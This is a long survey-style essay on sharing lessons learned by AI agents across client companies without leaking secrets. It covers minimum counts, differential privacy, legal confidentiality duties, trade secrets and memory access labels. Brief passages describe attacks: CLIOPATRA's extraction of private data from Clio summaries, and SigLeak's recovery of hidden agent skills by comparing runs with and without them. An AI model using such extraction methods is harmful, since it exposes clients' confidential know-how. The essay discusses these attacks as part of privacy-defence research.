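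Affiliated clients should count as one. *Magnitude tabular data* warns that the three largest contributions to a total may all come from branches of the same company, and tells offices to combine them before applying any rule. Clients can also be linked without shared ownership. The packager, its law firm and its bank are unrelated companies, but all three might have agents on the platform working on the same takeover, and each agent would discover the problem with the supply contracts. The chip-packager lesson would then have three supporters that are independent by any ordinary definition, even though all their evidence came from one deal. A platform would need to count separate events as well as separate clients, which requires it to know a good deal about its clients' business.

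Sharing a lesson can also inflate its support. Once a lesson is in the store, agents for other clients read it, follow it and succeed, and their trajectories seem to confirm it. If the platform counts those successes, a lesson that got in by mistake will soon appear well supported. Only clients whose agents hadn't yet seen the lesson should count towards the minimum number of supporting clients.

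Lessons can also have an equivalent of dominance. Suppose the trajectories of five packagers' agents all show that the order of heating steps matters, but only one packager's trajectories show the right order. If a lesson states the order, five clients support its general point, but only one supports the part worth keeping secret. A percentage rule doesn't apply directly, because there are no contributions to add up. One possible check is to distill the lesson again several times, leaving out a different client's trajectories each time. If the order disappears when one client's trajectories are left out, that client supplied it.

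The hardest decision is when to count two lessons as the same. One client's agent might write "ask suppliers early about change-of-control clauses" and another's "look for contract terms that lapse on a sale". A strict comparison would treat these as different, and few lessons would then have three supporters. A loose comparison would group them, which is dangerous if the platform counts every client in the group as a supporter but publishes the most specific wording. The platform should count a client only if that client's work supports every condition in the published text. Suppose a chip packager buying a rival, a retailer buying a warehouse company and a hospital group planning a merger all had trouble with suppliers. Their shared lesson is to check supply contracts for change-of-control clauses. Counting this way removes any mention of chip packaging without anyone having to recognise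 it as a clue.

But on a small platform, even harmless lessons may not get enough clients' support to be shared. If each of 40 clients has a 2% chance of secretly planning a takeover, the chance that three or more are planning one at the same time is about 4.6%. The platform could wait for support to build up over the years, but meanwhile the packager's competitors would make the same mistake with their own contracts.

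With a fixed minimum, the store's contents can also depend on whether a single client's work is included. If the minimum is three and a lesson has exactly three supporters, the lesson would not be in the store if any one of them had not taken part. Raising the minimum to ten only moves the problem to lessons with exactly ten supporters. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the count, which brings the rule closer to differential privacy.

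### Minimum counts in Clio and P2B

Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant Claude, applies a minimum count to text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation under instructions to omit private information. The system then groups similar summaries using embeddings and discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum prevents one person with hundreds of similar conversations from forming a group alone. A model then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

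*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. *CanaryBench* (2026) is another stress test for leaks in such summaries.

Anthropic's own audit found no leaks in the final descriptions. Its researchers had a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (entirely general), and counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text was private, falling to about 1.5% after the first summary. Almost all the final descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, half of which had invented private details added.

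It's hard to tell how much the minimum count contributed to this success. Most of the fall, from 10% to 1.5%, happened before Clio had counted anything. The rest followed both the minimum count and a second instruction to leave out private information, and the audit doesn't separate their effects. Like any check on wording, the scoring also can't account for what a particular reader already knows. A score of 4 means that someone could identify the source only with substantial additional context. A group about takeovers by chip packagers might well score 4 and pass, even though a competitor who knows the platform's client list has that context.

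Clio also works on a much larger scale. In one study it processed a million conversations from consumer accounts, and its published results exclude business customers. A minimum of 50 accounts would filter out little from that much data, but a platform with 40 clients that set the same minimum could never share anything.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum count and the final check, because coordinated abuse may involve only a few accounts, and it restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary version is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. A minimum count for lessons would also hold back rare but consequential ones, such as a warning about a software fault that has so far wiped only one client's database.

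*Privacy-Preserving Bandits* (Malekzadeh, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) describes P2B, a system that is closer to a shared store because agents use the results. These agents are small recommendation programs on people's devices, not language models. Each one suggests something, such as a news article, and learns from whether the user responds. It may occasionally send a report containing the suggestion, whether the user responded, and a code for the user's recent activity.

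The code comes from grouping similar patterns of activity. In the paper's example, a profile of three interests can take 66 values, which the system groups into six codes that each cover at least nine values. A program called the shuffler collects the reports on secure hardware, removes details such as network addresses and shuffles their order. It then drops every report whose code appears fewer than a set number of times in the batch. The rest go to a server, which uses them to update a shared model that new agents can start from.

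The system lost little accuracy by doing this. When each agent sent a report half of the time, accuracy on classification tasks fell by 2.6% and 3.6%, and the rate of clicks on advertisements rose by 0.0025. The random choice of whether to report, combined with the threshold, also gives P2B a differential privacy guarantee. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes a later design for similar agents, in which the shuffler holds reports until it has a full batch.

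P2B needs no rule for deciding when two lessons are the same, because every report uses a code from a fixed list. Lessons in free text have no such list, and a platform that made one would lose whatever didn't fit. P2B also applies its threshold to reports rather than users, so it counts users correctly only if nobody sends the same code twice in a batch. Counting clients requires knowing which client each lesson came from. On most platforms the operator would have that information, so a minimum count can hide a client from other clients but not from the company that runs the store.

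### Thresholds in competition law

US competition authorities once used similar numbers to decide when rivals could exchange data. Under 1996 guidance for health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to include figures from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the results could not let readers identify any provider's prices or pay.

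The 25% limit is far stricter than the 20% rule in the five-firm example, and would exclude both of the top two firms there. If no provider exceeds 25%, the providers outside the top two contribute at least half of the total, which is at least twice the largest contribution. The Justice Department nevertheless withdrew the guidance in February 2023, calling it outdated, and the Commission followed in July.

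The department's case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, shows what such limits may not prevent. According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), landlords sent the company details of individual leases every night, and its software used those details to advise competing landlords. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which the software may no longer use rivals' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and those models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The department responded to eight public comments in a Federal Register notice (2026) and stood by the terms.

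A minimum number of contributors would not have helped here. The landlords shared their data willingly, and the alleged harm fell on tenants and would have grown as more landlords took part. Shared lessons could cause the same kind of harm. If thirty landlords' agents learn that tenants in a certain city rarely move out over a 6% rent increase, sharing this helps all the landlords raise rents without exposing any one of them.

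The settlement does suggest that a platform could require a lesson to be old enough and broad enough, as well as supported by enough clients. According to *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the 12 months reflect the usual one-year lease, so the delay matches how long the information stays current. A lesson about the packager's takeover would have to wait until the company announces the deal. The order of the heating steps stays valuable for as long as competitors don't know it, so no fixed delay would make it safe to share.

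## The view that sharing needs a differential privacy guarantee

Supporters of differential privacy want a limit on leakage that holds whatever the recipient knows. A filter on wording works only if someone has correctly guessed what recipients already know. A minimum count needs less guesswork, but one client's participation can still decide whether a lesson appears. Dwork intends differential privacy to promise people that taking part won't affect them, no matter what other studies or datasets exist. On a platform, this guarantee would protect each client against a competitor with the client list, and even against someone who knew every other client's work in full.

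Such a limit would also hold if the model changed, because differential privacy constrains the process that produces the result. Clio instead instructs a model to leave out private information. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Urania* that a future model may be worse at following those instructions, which makes the system hard to maintain.

### What the definition promises

Let *D* be everything that all the clients contributed, and *D*′ the same data without one client's contribution. Let *M* be the whole process that turns the data into a shared store. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible stores,

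Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. This turns the comparison with and without the client's work into an inequality. With ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the packager's work as without it. The process has to involve chance. If a fixed process ever gave a different store without the packager, that store would be certain in one case and impossible in the other.

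The inequality also limits what a recipient can infer. Suppose a rival, based on everything else it knows, puts the chance that the packager is planning a takeover at 2%. The packager's data contains either takeover work or only ordinary work. Lin and colleagues explain that swapping one history for another counts as removing a client and then adding one, which doubles ε. With ε = 1, the rival's odds can therefore rise by a factor of at most exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises the probability from 2% to at most 13%. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.4%. With ε = 8, it is above 99.99%, which is no limit in practice, although a real attack might achieve far less.

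The δ allows for a small probability that these limits fail. A process that picked one of 40 clients at random and published all of that client's files would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/40. A platform should therefore choose a δ far below 1 divided by its number of clients, such as one in a million.

The definition protects secret methods well. If only the packager knows the order of its heating steps, a store built without the packager would not contain that order, so the probability that a store built with the packager contains it is at most δ. The drawback, as with a minimum count, is that the platform can almost never share a lesson that only one client could have taught.

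Even with the guarantee, a recipient can still learn whatever it could have learned from the other clients' work alone, as in the smoking study, and the platform that runs the process still sees the packager's files. The guarantee also covers only what the packager's own agents contributed. If the law firm's agent also worked on the takeover, removing the packager's data leaves the law firm's data in place. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for judging vendors' claims about it. The guidelines give the example of a vendor that guarantees its software makes re-identification impossible. A buyer needs to ask for ε, δ, and the unit of data that the guarantee covers.

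### Many records and many releases

Many systems protect a single record, such as one conversation or trajectory, so *D* and *D*′ differ by one record. Client-level protection requires *D*′ to leave out everything the client contributed. Researchers call this user-level protection when the contributors are people. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting*, a 2025 paper on choosing which items to publish, sets up its problem this way, with each user holding a set of items.

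Lin and colleagues give the general conversion from a record-level guarantee to one for a fact that runs through several records. If the fact affects *k* records, ε becomes *k*ε, and δ becomes

δ × (1 + exp(ε) + exp(2ε) + … + exp((*k* − 1)ε))

For a takeover that fills 30 trajectories, a record-level ε of 1 becomes 30, which permits a ratio of about ten trillion. A δ of one in a million grows past 1, which leaves no guarantee. To reach ε = 1 for the client by this route, a platform would have to cap each client at 30 trajectories and set the record-level ε to about 0.033. The same arithmetic applies to groups of clients. If the packager, its law firm and its bank all have agents working on the deal, the ε for their combined contribution is three times the ε for one client.

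Privacy loss also builds up over successive releases, which researchers call composition. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the releases add up, and so do the δ values. SkillClaw updates its skills every night, so a nightly ε of 1 would reach 365 in a year. More careful accounting can give smaller totals, but a platform still needs a privacy-loss budget, a limit set in advance at which it stops releasing updates. Losses don't add up across releases that draw on different clients, because each client's data enters only one release. Dividing the trajectories by topic would not keep clients separate, since one client may have work in every topic.

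Anything computed only from a protected output stays equally protected, because the computation adds no new information about the client. In an introductory chapter, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) list this immunity to post-processing among the inherent properties of differential privacy, along with composition and group privacy. A model can therefore translate a released lesson, merge it with others or turn it into code, and any number of agents can use it for years. The protection is no longer automatic once the model reads the trajectories again, for example to add an illustration.

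### A release rule for lessons

A platform could apply the definition to lessons by letting clients vote. It first publishes a fixed list of categories, such as "check supply contracts before a takeover", and draws up the list without looking at clients' work. Each client may support one category. The platform counts the supporters and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. With ε = 1, the noise is larger than 3 in either direction about 5% of the time. The platform then releases the category if the noisy count is above

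*T* = 1 + (1/ε) × ln(1/(2δ))

The noise protects clients in categories that have other supporters. Adding or removing one client shifts the count by one, which changes the probability of any noisy count by a factor of at most exp(ε). The threshold protects a client who is a category's only supporter. Without that client, the category would have no evidence behind it and the platform would not consider it, so its appearance would reveal the client's presence. Noise lifts a count of 1 above *T* with probability half of exp(−ε(*T* − 1)), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

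With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, *T* is about 14 clients. The threshold is soft, as the chances of release show:

| Clients supporting the lesson | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 13 | 16% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 17 | 97% |

With a noisy count, no single client decides whether a lesson is shared, as one can under a fixed minimum. But the noise can also allow a lesson to be shared with fewer supporters than the platform intended. *DPSQL+* (2026), a database tool, deals with this by checking both the exact count and the noisy one. A platform that has promised its clients a minimum of ten supporters could use the same method to keep that promise too.

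Suppose instead that each client may support ten lessons. One client can now change ten counts, so the noise must be ten times as wide, and up to ten lessons with a single supporter could each pass the threshold by chance. The threshold becomes *T* = 1 + (10/ε) × ln(10/(2δ)), or about 155 clients. This is the simplest accounting, and Gaussian noise would allow a lower threshold because its width need grow only with the square root of the number of lessons. Even then, allowing each client to support more lessons makes each lesson harder to release.

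The recipe comes from web search. After AOL released a search log that it wrongly thought anonymous, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues used noisy counts to decide which queries a search company could publish, in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009). *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces the idea from that paper to today's private query engines. It also credits earlier researchers with finding the best possible rule for cases where each contributor supports only one item. With the settings above, that rule would release a lesson with 14 supporters about 70% of the time instead of 44%. A lesson with three supporters would still have almost no chance of release, so even the best possible rule can't lower the threshold to three, a common minimum in official statistics.

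### Why the wording needs protection too

The vote protects only the choice of category. Suppose the category about supply contracts passes with 16 supporters, including the packager. If a model then reads the 16 clients' trajectories and writes the lesson, it might add that chip packagers should start early. That phrase would be very likely with the packager's work and very unlikely without it, which the definition forbids. The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover the lesson, because the model wrote it from the trajectories and not from the released category.

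The simplest solution is to write every lesson on the list in advance, from public knowledge, and use the vote to choose which ones to release. Agents would learn which known advice matters in practice, but they would get no new advice. To share new lessons, a platform has to generate their text under a privacy limit.

One tool for this is the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random from a fixed set of options, favouring those with high scores. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(ε × score / (2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one client can change any score. Suppose the platform has a dozen wordings and scores each by the number of clients whose agents it would have helped, so Δ = 1. With ε = 1, a wording that would have helped ten more clients than another is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely to be chosen, while one that would have helped one more client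 is only about 1.6 times as likely.

### Writing text by vote

*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of the same name that uses private examples to write a new prompt, meaning instructions for a model. Such prompts can badly leak private data. One unprotected method tested in the paper was meant to write instructions for telling positive text from negative, but it copied three training examples into the prompt almost word for word.

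DP-OPT builds the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It splits a batch of private examples into separate groups, and a model reads each group and votes for the next token. Each example is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. The method considers only the ten tokens with the most votes, adds noise to their vote counts, and may choose none if no token has a clear lead. If a second batch also yields no token, the prompt ends there. After producing several prompts, DP-OPT uses the exponential mechanism to pick the one that does best on a separate set of private examples.

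With ε = 8, prompts from DP-OPT reached an average accuracy of 81.4% on four classification tasks, compared with 82.2% for the same method without noise and 76.3% for the starting instruction alone. Most of the improvement over the starting instruction came from one task, sorting questions by type, where accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.7%. On judging film reviews, the private prompt did no better than the starting instruction. Stronger privacy left little room for new text, and with ε = 2, a sample prompt contained only the starting instruction.

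These figures measure protection for single examples. Hong and colleagues also set δ to one over the number of training examples, which on its own would allow a process to publish one example at random. To protect clients, the method would have to put all of a client's trajectories in the same group, so that each client had at most one vote on each token. Hong and colleagues describe combining hundreds of prompts so that the votes outweigh the noise, but a platform with 40 clients could supply at most 40 votes.

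*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model write variations on whole prompts without seeing any private examples. The system then scores each prompt on private examples, adds noise to the scores and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. Only the scoring uses up the privacy budget, so the model can write any number of variations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DP-ES averaged 88.1% with ε below 1. DP-OPT averaged 49.5% with very uneven results, because one bad token early on could spoil the rest of a prompt. A method without privacy protection reached 95.0%. On two of the other three tasks, DP-ES and DP-OPT scored about the same.

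The result is less encouraging for lessons than it looks. Each prompt's score was the share of ten examples that the model answered correctly, so it lay between 0 and 1, while the added noise had a standard deviation of 1. A prompt that was truly 10 percentage points better than another got the higher noisy score only about 53% of the time. The choice between prompts was therefore nearly random, and the 88.1% is probably due more to the model that wrote them than to the private examples. The paper leaves tests on genuinely sensitive data to future work. A model that never sees the trajectories could propose the packager's order of heating steps only by guessing. That is good for the packager, but it also rules out any other lesson that has to come from experience.

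Another approach is private few-shot generation, in which a model invents examples that resemble the private ones. Hong and colleagues describe a version by Tang and colleagues that combines the outputs of several prompts, each containing private examples. Agents can reuse the invented examples any number of times without further privacy loss. A platform could release invented trajectories and let every client's agents distill their own lessons from them. Lin and colleagues note that the method works from a fixed dataset in a single pass, so a platform that kept adding new work would need to account for the privacy loss from each round.

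### Urania's summaries from keywords

Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google built Urania, the closest differentially private counterpart to Clio. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper comparing such methods, calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio. Urania groups similar conversations with a private clustering algorithm, adds noise to each group's size and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone.

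In the last step, the model that writes the summary never sees a conversation, so its wording is post-processing and can't weaken the privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that applies Urania to requests to generate and edit images, stresses that the protection doesn't depend on a model removing private data perfectly.

But the summaries lose a lot of coverage. Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of conversations, and scored how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania captured. Urania scored 0.907 without noise, 0.723 with the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 with the strongest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, counting the budgets for grouping, group sizes, keyword counts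 and the keyword list. Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost 11% of its groups but 36% of its topic coverage, which suggests that the noise removed some kinds of conversation almost entirely.

Model judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. But both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, so this preference doesn't show that the private summaries were good. The judges also compared summaries of particular conversations, so their preference is weak evidence about the topics that disappeared.

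Keywords also suit a survey of topics better than a store of lessons. From "supplier, contract, takeover, waiver", a model can reconstruct the general advice about change-of-control clauses, but it could probably have produced that advice without the keywords. A list of common keywords could not convey a new procedure with its steps in the right order. Urania also protects only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues describe protecting everything one user contributes as an important open problem.

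### Choosing how to answer from memory

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential mechanism to what an agent reveals when it uses its memory. In its example, a meal-planning app asks a user's agent for advice. The agent never mentions diabetes, but the app could infer it from repeated suggestions that keep blood sugar low.

DP-MemView keeps a fixed public list of "views", which are instructions such as "give advice suited to controlling blood sugar". It chooses among them at random, favoring those that fit the user's memory. The model that writes the answers receives the chosen view instead of the memory itself. Each choice uses part of a budget for every sensitive attribute that the relevant memories could reveal. When a budget runs out, the system falls back on a generic view.

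Kim and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented memories that differed in one attribute. They used a classifier to predict, from 16 answers, which of the two memories the answers were based on. The results below are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a budget of ε = 2 per attribute. A distinguishability of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. The other columns score how much the answers were tailored to the attribute, for users whose memory supported that tailoring and for users whose memory didn't.

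| What guides the answers | Distinguishability | Tailoring the memory supports | Tailoring it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| Memory with sensitive items masked | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.109 |
| Full memory | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| DP-MemView | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| DP-MemView without the randomness | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |

DP-MemView makes the two users impossible to tell apart from their answers, so a user with diabetes and one without must be getting much the same advice. It appears to keep nearly all the usefulness of the full memory, but much of its gain over the generic instruction seems to come from tailoring more answers for everyone. It raised supported tailoring by 0.080 and unsupported tailoring by 0.075, though the comparison is rough because the two scores use different checklists. With the other two models, the gain was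 somewhat more selective. When Kim and colleagues removed the randomness and always chose the best view, the system tailored its answers to the right users much more reliably, but the classifier could again tell the users apart.

The guarantee covers attributes within one user's memory, not a whole client. It also depends on a policy that lists every memory from which someone could infer an attribute, and it doesn't cover changes to any memory the list misses. When two memories differ in several attributes, the privacy budgets for those attributes add up, so hiding everything about a client would require a much larger total budget than hiding one fact.

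### Client-level guarantees for shared lessons

No published system appears to offer client-level differential privacy for written lessons that agents share. Lin and colleagues surveyed 180 sources available by 10 November 2026 and describe three systems for sharing skills. FedSkillGit and FederatedSkill have no formal guarantee, and SkillLadder removes identifying details before sharing. Lin and colleagues also warn that finding no studies in a category doesn't prove that none exist.

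Some systems come close. P2B, in which small recommendation programs learn from one another's reports, has a formal guarantee, but its published analysis covers a single report, not a user's whole history. *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) describes adding noise for each participating model, but the models share numerical predictions about students, not written lessons. Google's Gboard keyboard limits how much each device can contribute when it trains a shared model with differential privacy. A system can add noise directly to predictions and model parameters because they are numbers, but a written lesson first has to pass through a vote, a score or a list of keywords.

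A platform could still give its clients the guarantee now by writing lessons in advance and releasing them under the voting rule. It is unclear whether agents would gain much from such a list, because the published experiments on shared stores tested lessons that models wrote freely from the trajectories.

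## The view that lessons should stay with the client unless the client agrees

A client gives an agent its files so that the agent can do the client's work. On this view, confidentiality is a promise to use the files only for that purpose. A platform that turns them into advice for somebody else breaks the promise, even if nobody could trace the advice to its source. Abstraction, minimum counts and random noise limit what a recipient can learn about the client, but the platform still needs the client's permission.

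By default, each lesson would therefore stay in a store that only the client's own agents can read, and would leave it only if the client agreed. SkillClaw instead shares lessons automatically overnight.

### What lawyers may carry from one client to the next

A lawyer who has handled thirty takeovers is more useful to the next client because of them, and nobody expects her to forget what she learned. The American Bar Association's model rules, on which nearly every US state bases its own, allow for this. According to a comment on the rule about former clients, general knowledge of a company's policies and practices will not ordinarily stop a lawyer from later taking a case against it, but knowledge of specific facts that matter to the new case ordinarily will.

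Without the client's informed consent, the rules forbid a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case or to use it to the client's disadvantage. The ban on such use can apply even when nobody else learns the information. In the association's example, a lawyer who knows that a client plans to buy several plots of land may not buy one of them first or advise another client to buy one. An agent could do the same harm by using a lesson from one client's work to advise another, even if the lesson names nobody.

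The duty not to reveal is also broad. The American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (Formal Opinion 511, 2024) applies it to lawyers who seek advice on email discussion lists. The duty covers everything about a case, including the client's name and facts already on the public record. Unless the client agrees, a lawyer may describe the case as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that a reader could work out, "then or later", who the client is or what the situation is.

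A 1998 opinion had let lawyers consult a colleague at another firm without asking the client, as long as they kept the case anonymous. The colleague could check for conflicts of interest and keep the matter quiet. A discussion list offers neither safeguard, and the opposing lawyer may be reading it. According to the 2024 opinion, the risk also grows when the facts are unusual or the readers belong to a small, specialised community. By this standard, sharing the chip-packager lesson on a platform with only one chip packager would require that client's consent, but sharing the general advice to check supply contracts would not.

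So the opinion supports only part of this view. It lets lawyers share general points without asking anyone, and its test resembles the earlier question of what a recipient could infer from background knowledge. But it goes further, because it also counts disclosures that do no harm. Suppose a lawyer asks a mailing list whether police may search a bin outside a house. Anyone who can guess the client learns that the police probably found something there. Even if this does no harm, the opinion states that "it is the client's decision whether to disclose" it.

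Lawyers may sometimes disclose a client's information without asking, because the client has implicitly authorised disclosures that help with the case, such as revealing facts in a settlement negotiation. A platform could hardly claim the same authority to send a lesson to other clients' agents, since sharing the lesson doesn't help the client it came from.

Not all lawyers accept such a broad duty. The association's opinions are advisory, as the UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* points out. Minnesota lets a lawyer reveal some information that is not privileged if the client hasn't asked for secrecy and the lawyer doesn't expect the disclosure to embarrass or harm the client. Commentary in the Minnesota Court Rules calls the 2024 opinion "overly restrictive" by comparison. A platform that followed Minnesota's approach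 would ask clients only about sharing lessons that might embarrass or harm them.

### AI tools that learn from client data

Lawyers in the same firm can normally discuss one another's clients unless a client has told them not to. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is stricter about "self-learning" AI tools, which learn from what their users enter. According to the passage quoted by The Bar Examiner, such a tool could improperly expose one client's information "even if the tool is used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm".

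Law Week Colorado's *ABA Warns Attorneys About AI Disclosures in New Ethics Opinion* explains how an AI tool might repeat information from one lawyer's case when another lawyer asks about a different one. The second lawyer might then pass it to a client or file it with a court. A colleague who remembers a confidence can at least recognise it as one, but the tool's output may not show where the information came from.

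The opinion therefore requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. Asking when a lesson is ready to share would be too late. If the platform in the takeover example learned across clients in this way, the law firm would need the packager's consent before its agent opened the packager's files.

Firms also use information barriers to keep clients' secrets apart. A law firm that hires someone from the other side of a dispute can keep that person off the case, block their access to the files and tell colleagues not to discuss it with them. Banks separate the staff who advise on a takeover from the staff who trade shares. People on opposite sides of the barrier don't discuss the matter with each other at all, so nobody has to judge whether a particular remark would reveal a client's confidential information.

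A platform could set up a similar barrier between the packager and its competitors, while letting a hospital group learn from the packager's takeover. But the platform would need to know which companies compete with each other, including those only planning to enter a market. The barrier would also have to cover the hospital group's later lessons, because they could carry the packager's experience to a competitor.

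### A lesson can be anonymous and still take a secret

Anonymity may not be enough to protect a client, as the order of the packager's heating steps shows most clearly. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can qualify even if no one can tell whose secret it is, so an anonymous lesson could still reveal the packager's trade secret.

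Trade secret law also separates an employer's secrets from an employee's general skill. An engineer who leaves the packager may take her understanding of how heat warps a chip, even though she gained it at the packager's expense. She may not take the order of the steps, even if she has only memorised it. In 1999, Washington State's Supreme Court held that a confidential customer list stays protected whether a departing employee copies it or memorises it. Rewording a secret as a lesson looks like a weak defence for the same reason.

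An agent has a weaker claim than the engineer to carry what it has learned to other work. She can't unlearn her trade and needs it to earn a living, while an agent has no living to earn and a platform can delete the text file that holds its lessons. But courts also protect general skill because the public gains when know-how spreads, and that reason applies to agents as much as to people. It gives a platform some grounds to share ordinary advice about supply contracts, but not the heating order.

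Procedures like this are valuable, and other agents can recover them from a record of the work. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, gave agents private skills for 75 specialised tasks, in areas such as DNA analysis and the calibration of control systems. The skills contained formulas, thresholds and checks that the task instructions didn't reveal. The researchers then let other agents learn from records of the skilled agents at work, without showing them the skills. Averaged over six models, the results were:

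| What the agent had | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.2% |
| Lessons drawn from the records, by three methods | 50.1% to 53.9% |
| The private skills themselves | 58.1% |

The records gave agents between 44.7% and 67.1% of the skills' benefit, measured by a score that gave credit for partly finished work. The agents were tested on the same tasks that the records came from, so they might have gained less on new tasks.

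Xu and colleagues then rewrote the records to hide the formulas, thresholds and tool choices. Agents that learned from the rewritten records scored slightly worse on the partial-credit measure than agents with no skills at all. Evidently, the records had been useful because of the protected material. If the same is true of the packager's process, no rewording of the lesson would both help a competitor and keep the secret.

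The rewriting also depended on the skills' owner. A model read the owner's private skill files to list what needed protection, and a person tidied the list. A platform has no such list for the packager, and it may take the heating steps for ordinary good practice. On this view, that is a practical reason to ask the client, the only party that knows which of its methods are secret.

SigLeak, the attack on hidden skills in *Agent Skills Matter*, also recovered useful procedures. It had an agent attempt each of up to twelve tasks twice, once normally and once with an instruction to use no skills, and compared the two attempts. Agents using the reconstructed skills had success rates an average of 6.88 percentage points higher than agents told not to use the originals. People already pay for such skills, and one marketplace reported more than $100,000 in payments to their creators by July 2026.

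### Labels that follow the data

The simplest way to apply this view is to give each client a separate store. But an agent that works for several clients could still read one client's file and write about it elsewhere. Information-flow control guards against this by labelling each piece of data and carrying the label over to anything a system makes from it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a label can be a list of authorised readers. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. *Flowsh* (2026) describes checking such labels before each tool call an agent makes.

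When a platform applies this rule, only the packager may read its own trajectories and only a retailer may read the retailer's, so nobody is authorised to read a lesson drawn from both. Under a minimum count, a lesson is safer when more clients support it, but the label rule still blocks it completely. Sharing it requires a deliberate exception, which security researchers call declassification, from every client whose work went into it.

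In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) builds such a system for a personal agent that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. Each memory's audience is whoever was present when the agent recorded it. If the agent can't identify those people, it doesn't save the memory. When the system summarizes several memories, it either limits the summary to people who may see all of them or makes a separate summary for each audience. The agent retrieves a memory only if everyone now in the conversation may see it.

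An explicit grant can let more people see a memory, but it covers only that item and the people it names, not anything later derived from the item. If a platform adopted this rule, the packager could release a lesson without releasing every future version of it. The packager would also have to approve each revision, which would be difficult with a store that rewrites its skills every night.

Liu tested the design on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts that it assembled for the model contained a forbidden memory, whereas 82% of the contexts from an unrestricted search did. The design prevents such leaks as long as the system identifies people correctly. More surprisingly, the restricted search also found 97% of the relevant memories that people were entitled to see, compared with 67% for the unrestricted one, because facts about other people no longer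 crowded them out. This shows that separation needn't make an agent worse at using what a client already owns. The test didn't measure what clients lose by never seeing strangers' lessons.

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a design from Microsoft, instead has a model decide what is private. Under its prompt, personal preferences, individual schedules and health or financial details count as private, while team deadlines and organisational announcements count as public. The search index then hides private memories from everyone but their owner, using fixed rules that a persuasive request can't change.

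But this protection depends on the model labelling memories correctly. In tests with 93 simulated users, the best of five models labelled 96.0% of memories correctly and the worst 89.5%. If a model marked a private memory public, AIM's index would show it to every user. The prompt gives the model little guidance on the heating order, which is neither a personal detail nor a team announcement. Liu's system avoids this difficulty because its labels depend on who was present when the agent recorded the memory, not on how sensitive the text looks.

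*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a design from Accenture, keeps both private and shared memories and allows permissions to change over time. The system records which agents and resources contributed to each memory. When someone asks for a memory, the system checks it against that person's current permissions. An employee who loses access to a set of files could therefore also lose access to what an agent learned from them.

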